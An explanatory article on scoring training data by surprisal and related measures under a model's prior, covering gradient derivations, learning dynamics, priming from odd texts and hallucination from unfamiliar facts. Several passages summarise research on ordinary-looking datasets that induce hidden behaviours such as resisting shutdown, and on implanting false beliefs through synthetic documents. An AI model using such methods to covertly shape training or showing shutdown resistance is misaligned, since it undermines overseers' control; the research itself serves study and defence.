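# Scoring training data by how far it departs from what the model would already produce

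## What a model would already produce, and how distance from it is measured

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. It can therefore give a probability to a new training example before being trained on it. These probabilities are the model's prior. An example is close to the prior if its text is roughly what the model would have written anyway, and far from it otherwise. Researchers use this distance as a score to choose training data and to estimate how training on it will affect the model.

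The score depends on the model as well as the text. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and measured how probable those solutions were under several smaller models. Qwen-3-14B gave a typical token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability of about 0.52, while LLaMA-3.1-8B gave it about 0.39. Training on the solutions may also change the two models by different amounts, because the gradient, the correction to a model's parameters computed in a training step, had a length of about 34 for Qwen and 53 for LLaMA. However, the models differ in size and design, so these lengths are only roughly comparable, and a larger correction need not produce a larger change in behaviour or an improvement.

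### How models learn from text

Most language model training uses next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pre-training repeats this over an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of prompts and responses, to teach the model to reproduce the responses. The base model is the model before the training under discussion, even if it has already gone through other rounds of training.

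In distillation, the model being trained, called the student, learns from responses written by another model, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text alone, or from the probabilities the teacher gave to each candidate token at each position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely.

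The field's terms for where a text came from also come from reinforcement learning, which calls the model in training the "policy". On-policy data is text sampled from that model, and off-policy data is text from any other source. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the feedback each kind gives. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text gives the student feedback on every token, but in situations that the teacher reaches and the student may never reach. Reinforcement learning trains the student in situations it does reach, but gives only one grade per response. Distillation can also be on-policy, with the student writing the text and the teacher scoring each token, which combines both advantages.

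On-policy text tends to lie close to the prior, since the prior produced it. Off-policy text can lie at any distance.

### Surprisal, perplexity and KL divergence

The basic quantity is the surprisal of a token, for which "negative log-likelihood" is another name:

$$s_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. A token the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero, and the value climbs without limit as the probability falls towards zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. The surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole response, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average over the $T$ tokens:

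$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big)$$

Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02. Their surprisals are 0.22, 0.69 and 3.91 nats. The mean is 1.61 and the perplexity is 5, the same as if each token had been drawn from five equally likely options. The third token accounts for 81% of the total surprisal, and without it the perplexity would be 1.6.

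Real text is lopsided in much the same way. The relevant measure is entropy, the surprisal the model should expect at a position before it sees which token comes:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that in written-out reasoning by language models, about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth had more than 0.672. A few positions account for most of the uncertainty, so they largely determine the average entropy of a response.

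A single confident mistake can raise perplexity sharply, so perplexity also mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. In a series of two-way choices, one model might be right nine times in ten, assigning the true option a probability of 0.99 each time it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Its perplexity would be 2.0. A less confident model might be right only eight times in ten, assigning the true option 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its perplexity would be 1.8, which is lower and therefore better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) warns against choosing between models by perplexity for this reason.

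KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\big]$$

To estimate the divergence, one samples text from $P$, scores it under both models and averages the difference in log-probability. The result depends on which model comes first. If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens while a student puts 0.98 on one and 0.02 on the other, the divergence is 1.27 nats with the teacher first and 0.60 with the student first. The values differ because the first model's probabilities set the weight of each token in the average. The token the student rarely produces has a weight of 0.5 with the teacher first, but only 0.02 with the student first.

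The two measures are connected. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the link from the definition of KL divergence. If $D$ is the distribution the training responses come from and $p$ is the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D \,\|\, p) + H(D)$$

The left side is average surprisal, which is also the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes. The right side is the divergence between the data and the model plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot reduce. For example, a model that gives each face of a fair die a probability of one sixth matches the distribution of rolls exactly, so the divergence is zero, but its average surprisal is still 1.79 nats per roll. High surprisal can therefore mean either that the model is far from the data or that the data are inherently unpredictable.

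### Four ways to score a response

The score that takes the least compute is the average surprisal of the whole response. It needs one forward pass (a single run of the model over the text) and no generation or training. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found strong support for this score. They fine-tuned 1,070 models from twelve base models and ten datasets, and found that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model brought larger gains on benchmarks. Perplexity predicted the gains better than response length or topic similarity to the test questions did. But the ten datasets differ in many ways, so the correlation cannot show that low perplexity caused the gains.

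When Yang and colleagues held the problems fixed and varied only the teacher, the pattern weakened. For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had almost the same average surprisal, 0.825 and 0.820 nats, but training on QwQ-32B's solutions made the student more accurate by over four percentage points. Neither the teachers whose text had the lowest surprisal nor those whose text had the highest produced the best students. An average also doesn't show where in a response the surprisal is high. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning, partly addresses this by recording the standard deviation of the token surprisals alongside their mean, which at least distinguishes a uniformly unusual dataset from a mostly ordinary one with a few tokens of very high surprisal.

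A narrower remedy is to score a single key word. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts, such as a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ends by tying joy to the colour vermilion. The score is the probability the model assigns to "vermilion" at that point before training. Across 1,320 texts, it predicted how far the word would later leak into unrelated answers better than seven other measures, including the text's length and the overall loss on it. Computing the score again takes one forward pass, but someone has to name the word. This was easy for Sun and colleagues because they built their texts around twelve chosen words, whereas a page of legal advice or a long proof may have no such word. The score also misses anything odd in the rest of the text.

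Both of these scores use the probability the model gives to an existing text. Another method is to sample the model's own answers to the same prompt and compare them with the text. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) sampled as many responses from each model as there were human responses to the prompt. It then measured the distance between the two groups using a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. It also computed the surprisal of the human responses, because a model may give human text a fair probability and still rarely write anything like it. Sampling is much slower than scoring, since the model has to generate its answers token by token. A small sample will also miss responses the model rarely gives. The result also depends on how the embedding model measures similarity, and a true sentence and a false one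 on the same subject may be close together in its vectors.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, place earlier responses in a base model's context and measure how surprising the next one still is, so they don't need an embedding model. They use this to measure the diversity of a set of responses, but the same procedure could compare a training response with the model's own samples.

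The last kind of score is the log-probability contrast, which compares the same response in two contexts:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $s$ is an added context, often a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, pick rows from an ordinary dataset by giving a teacher model a system prompt that describes a trait and keeping the responses whose probability rises most. (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a version for pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which subtracts one response's contrast from the other's.) Computing the contrast takes two forward passes. Whatever makes a response improbable in both contexts, such as a rare surname, largely cancels out. The response's starting probability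 largely cancels out too. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 both give a contrast of 0.69 nats. The score can only be used to find traits that somebody has thought to write into $s$.

### What distorts the score

Length distorts both total and average surprisal. The total grows with every token, so a long response looks less likely than a short one even if each of its tokens is easy to predict. Averaging fixes this but can make short responses look more surprising, because early tokens have little context to make them predictable and make up a larger share of a short text. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the three teachers with the shortest solutions (about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens, against 8,800 or more for the rest) had the highest average surprisal under all five students. Those three also came from model families that none of the students belonged to, so it is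 hard to tell how much of the gap comes from length and how much from style. Length alone correlated with the students' final accuracy about as well as average surprisal did (0.53 against 0.49).

Models also split text into tokens differently, which makes per-token averages hard to compare between models. Some of the difference between Qwen and LLaMA on DeepSeek-R1's solutions may come from this. Khoriaty and colleagues divide by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

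Layout and phrasing also affect surprisal. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that line breaks and common mathematical commands dominate the positions where models are most uncertain. The least probable tokens are different, and many are words like "But" and "Wait" that change the direction of an argument. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) finds a good deal of filler among its low-probability tokens. "Okay" and "Alright", for example, are interchangeable, so each takes probability from the other. A response can therefore have higher surprisal because of its opening word or line breaks, even when its content is exactly what the model would have said.

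Random text scores as very surprising but teaches nothing. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, tested how much this affects scoring by inserting noise tokens into training text. A score based on low probability placed 40% of the noise in its top tenth of tokens, and a score based on entropy placed 55% there, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Their own score, which considers a token's rank among the alternatives, placed 26% there. Low surprisal doesn't guarantee quality either. Among a handful of sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a short, well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

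The distortion with the largest consequences is that surprisal does not depend on how the model distributed probability among the other tokens. A token with a probability of 0.02 always has a surprisal of 3.91 nats. If the model spread its probability evenly over fifty reasonable continuations, the entropy at that position is also 3.91 nats, and this token was as likely as any of the others. If the model instead put 0.98 on a single different token, the entropy is about 0.1 nats, and the training text contradicts a prediction the model made with near certainty.

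Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second situation a "confident conflict". Their example is the label "truncated icosahedron" where the model would have predicted "ball". When they plotted probability against entropy, tokens from the model's own samples either had high probability or fell where the model was unsure, while off-policy fine-tuning data contained a distinct cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy. Checking for conflicts takes almost no extra compute, because entropy comes from the same forward pass as surprisal. For multiple-choice questions, *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes a simpler check that flags an example whenever the base model gives a wrong answer a probability above some threshold. It also reports that such errors tend to be hard to correct by fine-tuning.

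### Surprise to the model and surprise to a reader

None of these numbers measures what a person would find surprising. Surprisal jumps when a text says "essentially" where the model expected "basically", though a reader would hardly notice. Text that would surprise a reader can also have low surprisal. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignores that the ice melts. A larger model, scoring the attempt token by token, assigns low probability to the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong but high probability to the wrong final answer, which a reader who knows about ice would notice. This happens because surprisal is always conditional on the preceding text, so an error that follows predictably from an earlier one has low surprisal.

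People can also be surprised by how a text affects a model, even when the text itself is dull. Ye and colleagues searched for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but bring out some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They call a dataset surprising when its readers fail to predict its effect. In tests on 64 such datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly picked out a behaviour the data would induce in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard for readers to predict, so people would probably do better on ordinary training data. Like the researchers, the frontier model read the examples and reasoned about them, so its score does not measure how probable the text was under the model that trained on it.

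## How surprise enters the training update

Training on a token changes the model more when the model assigned that token a low probability. A few lines of calculus show that this relationship is exact for the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities.

### The push from one token

At each position the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers, the logits $z$, become probabilities through the softmax function:

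$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Training raises the log-probability of the token $y$ that occurred in the text, which is $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Raising $z_v$ slightly changes the first term only if $v$ is the observed token, and it increases the second term at a rate of exactly $p_v$. The derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y] - p_v$$

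where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other. This difference between what occurred and what the model predicted is the residual. If the logits could move freely, a training step would change them by the residual times the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step.

Suppose there are only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the push on each logit for each token the training text might contain.

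| Token in the text | Surprisal (nats) | First logit | Second logit | Third logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.90) | 0.11 | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Second (0.09) | 2.41 | −0.90 | +0.91 | −0.01 |
| Third (0.01) | 4.61 | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |

Training on the third token pushes about ten times as hard as training on the first, but its surprisal is 44 times as high, so surprisal exaggerates the difference. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) proves that the absolute values of the push add up to $2(1 - p_y)$, which in reinforcement learning is multiplied by a weight that depends on the response's grade. The push therefore levels off as the token's probability, $p_y$, approaches zero. A token with a probability of one in a million has three times the surprisal of the third token but pushes only 1% harder. In the earlier three-token example, the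 token with 81% of the surprisal accounts for only 58% of the total push.

The total push is the same however the model spread the rest of its probability, but the direction differs. Nearly all of the downward push falls on a single token if the model confidently favoured that token over the one in the training data, whereas many tokens each go down slightly if the model was unsure.

A real model cannot set its logits freely. It can only change parameters that all its predictions share, so the residual has to pass back through every layer. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that for one token the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1 - p$. *ProFit* (2026) derives a similar lower bound for supervised fine-tuning, on the assumption that the parameters can move the logits in any direction. Neither proof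 guarantees that a less likely token has the larger gradient, because the multiples depend on the layers and may lie far apart. Measurements are better evidence. Yang, Luo and colleagues found gradients roughly proportional to $1 - p$. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as long as that of all tokens together, and tokens above 0.8 produced one half as long. (A part can exceed the whole because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel.)

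Since tokens share parameters, updating on the surprising ones can also determine how the probabilities of the rest change. During reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, Yang, Luo and colleagues updated a 7-billion-parameter model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those tokens themselves did. In an ordinary update on all tokens, slightly under half of the tokens above 0.75 that training was supposed to make more likely became more likely.

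Yang, Luo and colleagues got better results on puzzles by giving improbable tokens less weight. But the Qwen Pilot Team got better results on mathematics by giving them more weight, and performance dropped when the team kept the model from sampling its least likely tokens during training. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of an update alone whether it will help.

### Why the model's own samples cancel out

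If the training tokens at a position follow a distribution $q$, the residual averaged over many tokens is $q - p$, the true frequencies minus the predicted ones. This is the average push on the logits. When the tokens are sampled from the model itself, $q$ equals $p$ and the average push is zero.

The table confirms this. The model would produce the first token 90% of the time, the second 9% and the third 1%, so the average push on the first logit is $0.90 \times 0.10 - 0.09 \times 0.90 - 0.01 \times 0.90 = 0$. The other two columns also average zero, because in each column frequent small pushes in one direction balance rare large ones in the other.

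The same holds for whole responses and for all the parameters $\theta$ of a network:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Statisticians call this the score function identity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *DRIFT*, a method for estimating which training examples improve a model, to prove that the expected first-order shift in the parameters is zero if the target responses are the model's own (Theorem 1). Their estimates are reliable only for small shifts, so they replace reference answers with samples from the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3, the average compressed gradient had a length of 5.495 on reference answers and 0.123 on the model's own. For OpenR1-Distill, a reasoning model of the same size, the lengths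 were 0.337 and 0.007.

The identity holds on average, but each sample still pushes the model, and the pushes from a small set of samples will not cancel exactly. Ten samples from the three-token model have a 90% chance of not including the third token. If they contain the first token nine times and the second once, the average push is (0, +0.01, −0.01), and the third token becomes less likely only because it was not sampled.

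Changing the sampling temperature also breaks the balance. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favours tokens that are already likely. At a temperature of 0.6, the model in the example would produce the first token 98% of the time, and the average push would be about (+0.08, −0.07, −0.01). Training on such samples makes the most likely token even more likely. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and also cut off the least likely tokens, so their theorem does not strictly cover their own samples. The short gradients suggest, however, that the error was small compared with that from reference answers.

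Selection by correctness has a larger effect. If only the second token leads to a right answer and a developer discards the rest, the push becomes (−0.90, +0.91, −0.01). Reinforcement learning depends on this imbalance, because a balanced set of samples would teach the model nothing on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they violate the theorem's condition by counting correct samples positively and incorrect ones negatively. The average gradient was still short, at 0.092 for Olmo3 and 0.008 for OpenR1-Distill.

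Finally, a fixed set of samples represents the current model only until the first update. After that, $p$ changes but the frequencies in the set don't, and repeated passes pull the model towards those frequencies. Ten samples without the third token would eventually drive its probability towards zero. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenR1-Distill directly on its own correct answers to about 8,500 questions, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 57.2% to 49.3%. They attribute the drop to overfitting on narrow patterns. The run combined a small sample, a low temperature and selection by correctness, so their separate effects can't be determined from it.

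### How the push reaches other prompts

So far the push has acted on the prompt in the training example. To find its effect on a different prompt $x'$, one follows it into the parameters and out again. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that records how each logit on prompt $x$ responds to each parameter. A training step changes the parameters by $\eta J(x)^\top r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ is the residual. The logits on $x'$ then change by $J(x')$ times that amount. Converting logits to log-probabilities gives

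$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, r(x, y), \qquad K(x', x) = J(x')\,J(x)^\top$$

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies this decomposition to language models, following earlier work by Ren and others on classifiers. The residual $r$ determines how strongly the training example drives the update, and the similarity term $K$, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines which prompts the update affects. If two prompts depend on the parameters in unrelated ways, $K$ is close to zero, and training on the first hardly changes the model's predictions for the second.

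The remaining factor, $A$, keeps the probabilities adding up to one, and it can raise the probability of a token that the training text never contained. When the three-token model trains on the third token, the second logit falls by 0.09, but the first falls by ten times as much. With a learning rate of 1 and freely moving logits, the second token's probability would rise from 0.09 to 0.17.

Ren and Sutherland demonstrated the effect of the similarity term in a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. Learning from a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for pictures that look similar, such as a 9. They then fine-tuned six language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and tracked the log-probabilities of responses that the models never trained on. Rephrasings of a training response became more likely at first and less likely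 later, while random strings of words became less likely throughout.

The decomposition accounts for both patterns. The rephrasings are similar to the training response, so training on it also raises their probability at first. As the model learns the response, the residual shrinks and this effect weakens, while the response keeps taking probability from everything else. The random strings are so unlike the response that this effect never raises their probability.

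Training against a response reverses the signs of the logit changes. Pushing down the third token changes the logits by (+0.90, +0.09, −0.99), and most of the probability it loses goes to the first token, which was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They observed it in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the models' own top choices rose from −113 to −63, while most other responses they tracked, including the preferred ones, became less likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable, so surprise also matters for text the model should avoid.

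*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares the residual to a force that the other terms redirect, and extends the analysis to reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the analysis to models that take images as well as text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study why models refuse harmless requests, but analyzes only the first token of the response because whole sequences are too complex.

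### What it means for the prior to matter more than the content

In this decomposition, an example's content determines which token gets the 1 in the residual and also affects the similarity term. The model's prior probabilities supply the rest of the residual. An example's effect depends more on the prior than on the content if changing the probabilities while keeping the text fixed would alter the effect more than changing the text while keeping the probabilities fixed.

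If a second model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, training on the third token raises its logit by 0.10 instead of 0.99, even though the text is the same. In the limiting case, the model trains on its own samples, and their average effect is zero to first order, whatever they are about.

Content matters more than surprise in determining which behaviour changes. Two equally surprising texts, one about medicine and one about chess, may change the model by the same amount but affect quite different prompts. Surprise and similarity can also offset each other. If similarity were a single number, a residual of 0.99 with a similarity of 0.1 would have about the same effect on another prompt as a residual of 0.10 with a similarity of 1. Anyone who claims that the prior matters more therefore has to specify which effect they mean. The claim is most plausible for the overall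 size of the change and least plausible for the change on one particular prompt.

The similarity term depends on more than what a text says. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much they differed in meaning. Training on one text can apparently change how a model responds to another on an unrelated subject if the two share a style. The term also varies between models that assign identical probabilities, because it depends on how their parameters produce those probabilities. Two models with the same prior may therefore react differently to the same text.

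### Where the first-order picture fails

Everything above describes one small step of plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If every gradient in a run were ten times larger, the steps would stay almost the same. Within a run, surprising tokens still affect the update most, because the optimizer rescales the summed gradient of all tokens in a batch, and surprising tokens contribute most to that sum.

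Gradient clipping has a similar effect because it shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 1, the gradients of length 34 and 53 that Qwen and LLaMA had on DeepSeek-R1's solutions would both shrink to length 1.

Another problem is that the similarity term changes as the model learns. *LARK* (2026), a method for choosing training data, assumes that it stays nearly constant. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) shows when such an assumption is safe. It adds a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their starting values, and proves a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its first-order approximation. The limit grows with the length of training and with the square of the model's initial error on the training data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for data far from what the model already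 produces, which is where surprise should matter most. However, the proof covers squared error, not surprisal, and the approximation may be good even where the limit is loose.

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested the approximation over whole training runs. In one version, they taught a model 320 invented facts, chose 64 of them to protect, and then trained it on 128 new facts for 40 or 80 steps of plain gradient descent with clipping. In the other, they protected 64 true facts the model already knew and trained it on false statements about other subjects. For each protected fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model has forgotten a fact once its margin falls below zero.

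Su and Zhang built the first-order model from measurements. They nudged the parameters at some point in a training run, replayed the rest of the run, and recorded how the margins changed. For new nudges of a similar size, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But five predictions about forgetting that they had registered in advance all failed. One statistic had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.639, but on new facts the correlation was only 0.075.

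The likely reason is that the parameters moved too far for the approximation to hold. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any for which the approximation had been checked. Random variation between batches alone moved the parameters about ten times too far in an ordinary 40-step run. The optimizer also mattered. Under plain gradient descent, doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect for the whole run, but under Adam this held for only about ten steps.

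The measurements could still support a weaker claim, an upper limit on the chance that the model forgets a given fact. A simple version of this limit assumes that the response to a nudge stays constant during the run. It covered 81% of the facts that qualified for the test but failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions, on 34 facts in total. For each of these facts, the change in response during the run could have moved the margin by at least its distance from the forgetting boundary. A stricter version excludes all such facts. It held in every condition, and none of the facts it covered was lost in 34,256 checks, but it covered only 24% of the qualifying facts. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern in the failures only after seeing the results, and their two confirmatory studies added just three failing facts, so the pattern needs more testing.

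Su and Zhang could not forecast what the model would forget, even though their measurements contained far more information about each run than a surprisal score does. They did not test surprisal itself, and a surprisal score may still rank examples usefully, because a ranking can be right even when the predicted size of every effect is wrong.

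## Improbable facts: spillover, hallucination and forgetting

Surprisal can rank some side effects of training even when a first-order model cannot forecast them. Sun and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained models on one odd text at a time and gave them unrelated sentences to complete. After training on the text that ties joy to vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. Before training, it had completed such sentences with high-probability, ordinary answers, such as "grey" for sand. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. It is a form of spillover, a change in a model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training example.

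### The Outlandish experiments

Sun and colleagues used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate the 1,320 texts, a dataset they call Outlandish. Each text leads up to one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Every keyword has ten texts in each of eleven categories, which range from true facts through dull stories, exaggerations and falsehoods to words in random order. The same keyword is therefore probable to a model in some texts and improbable in others.

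Each text had its own training run. Sun and colleagues took a model that was training on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles, eight examples to a batch, and replaced one of the eight with the Outlandish text for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They used three model families, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama, and computed two scores for each text:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)}, \qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(w \mid t)}{p_{\text{before}}(w \mid t)}\right]$$

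Here $w$ is the keyword, $c$ is the text before it, and $t$ is a test prompt on the same theme, such as an unfinished sentence about the colour of sand. The memorization score, $S_{\text{mem}}$, measures how well the model learned the text, and the priming score, $S_{\text{prime}}$, measures how far the keyword spread to the test prompts. A score of 1 means no change. If training raises the keyword's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one test prompt and from 0.01 to 0.02 after another, the priming score is the average of 100 and 2, which is 51. Prompts where the keyword was least probable before training therefore affect the score most.

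The less probable the keyword was before training, the more it spread afterwards. Texts caused very little priming unless their keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand (a surprisal of 6.9 nats). The pattern held in all three model families and in both kinds of training. The denominators in the priming score are the same for all 110 texts that share a keyword, so dividing by small numbers does not explain the pattern.

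Other measures, including the text's readability and the entropy at the keyword's position, predicted priming less reliably. This suggests that the keyword's improbability matters more than the model's general uncertainty at that position.

Even when the text appeared in only one batch out of twenty, three appearances were enough to produce the priming pattern. When the model was trained on two texts with different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone. However, priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, so "vermilion" turned up mostly where the prompt called for a colour. The relationship was also much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the model's prompt instead of training on it.

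They could not explain the pattern. The residual doesn't account for it, because a keyword with a probability of 0.01 already has a residual of 0.99, yet such keywords hardly spread. Another possible explanation is that an improbable keyword's probability has further to rise, so large updates continue for longer. Memorization and priming should then rise together, which they did over the first five training steps in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama.

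### Two ways to reduce the spread

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising the probability should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method they call "stepping stones". They took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini rewrite them less tersely. Each rewrite had to keep the same facts, introduce a closely related word first, and use the keyword only once, at the end. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion. Its rewrite first described the banana as "a bright red-orange color", which makes "vermilion" much easier to predict.

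The rewrites greatly increased the keywords' probability, and the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original texts. The drop is better evidence than the correlation that low probability causes priming, because Sun and colleagues changed the probability themselves. Some of the drop could have come from chance, since they had picked the texts with the most extreme scores. But priming fell less with simpler rewrites that shuffled the sentences, and with texts that spelled out the consequences of the claim.

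The rewriting also changed more than the keyword's probability. It can lengthen a text, which may reduce the keyword's share of the training signal. It adds related words too, but the priming score counts only the keyword. If a model trained on the banana rewrite started describing sand as red-orange, the score would not reflect that. A cleaner test would change the model's probability for the keyword without changing the text.

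The other method, "ignore-top-k", changes the update instead of the text. After 20 batches, Sun and colleagues compared the parameters with their values before the text appeared and undid the largest 8% of the changes. Median priming fell by 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The researchers found the method by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes had preserved both memorization and priming, but keeping only the next largest 15% had reduced priming. The model can evidently learn the text without its largest parameter changes, but nobody has explained why those changes account for so much of the priming.

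A fact that spreads widely need not be well integrated into what the model knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents per false fact. Training on these documents alone made the model bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions. To reduce this, they added an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Plausible falsehoods then mostly survived challenges and follow-up questions, but falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

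### Facts the model does not know

Most fine-tuning data is less strange than Outlandish, but it often contains true facts that the model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that such data teaches models to hallucinate, or make fluent but false statements. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with short factual questions and a PaLM 2 model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

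To find out which questions the model could already answer correctly, they first prompted it with each question several times, using ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "HighlyKnown" if the most likely answer was right with every set, "MaybeKnown" if it was right with only some sets, and "WeaklyKnown" if it was never right but at least one random sample was. If none of the 170 answers was right, the fact was "Unknown". These categories are a coarse measure of the model's prior, based on sampling instead of surprisal.

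Gekhman and colleagues then varied the share of Unknown facts in training sets of a fixed size. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, removing the Unknown facts made almost no difference. By then, the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did clear harm. A simple regression fits test accuracy, in percent, during training:

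$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and Unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. The fit explains 86% of the variation. When the model was trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes, so unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy only once the model had learned them.

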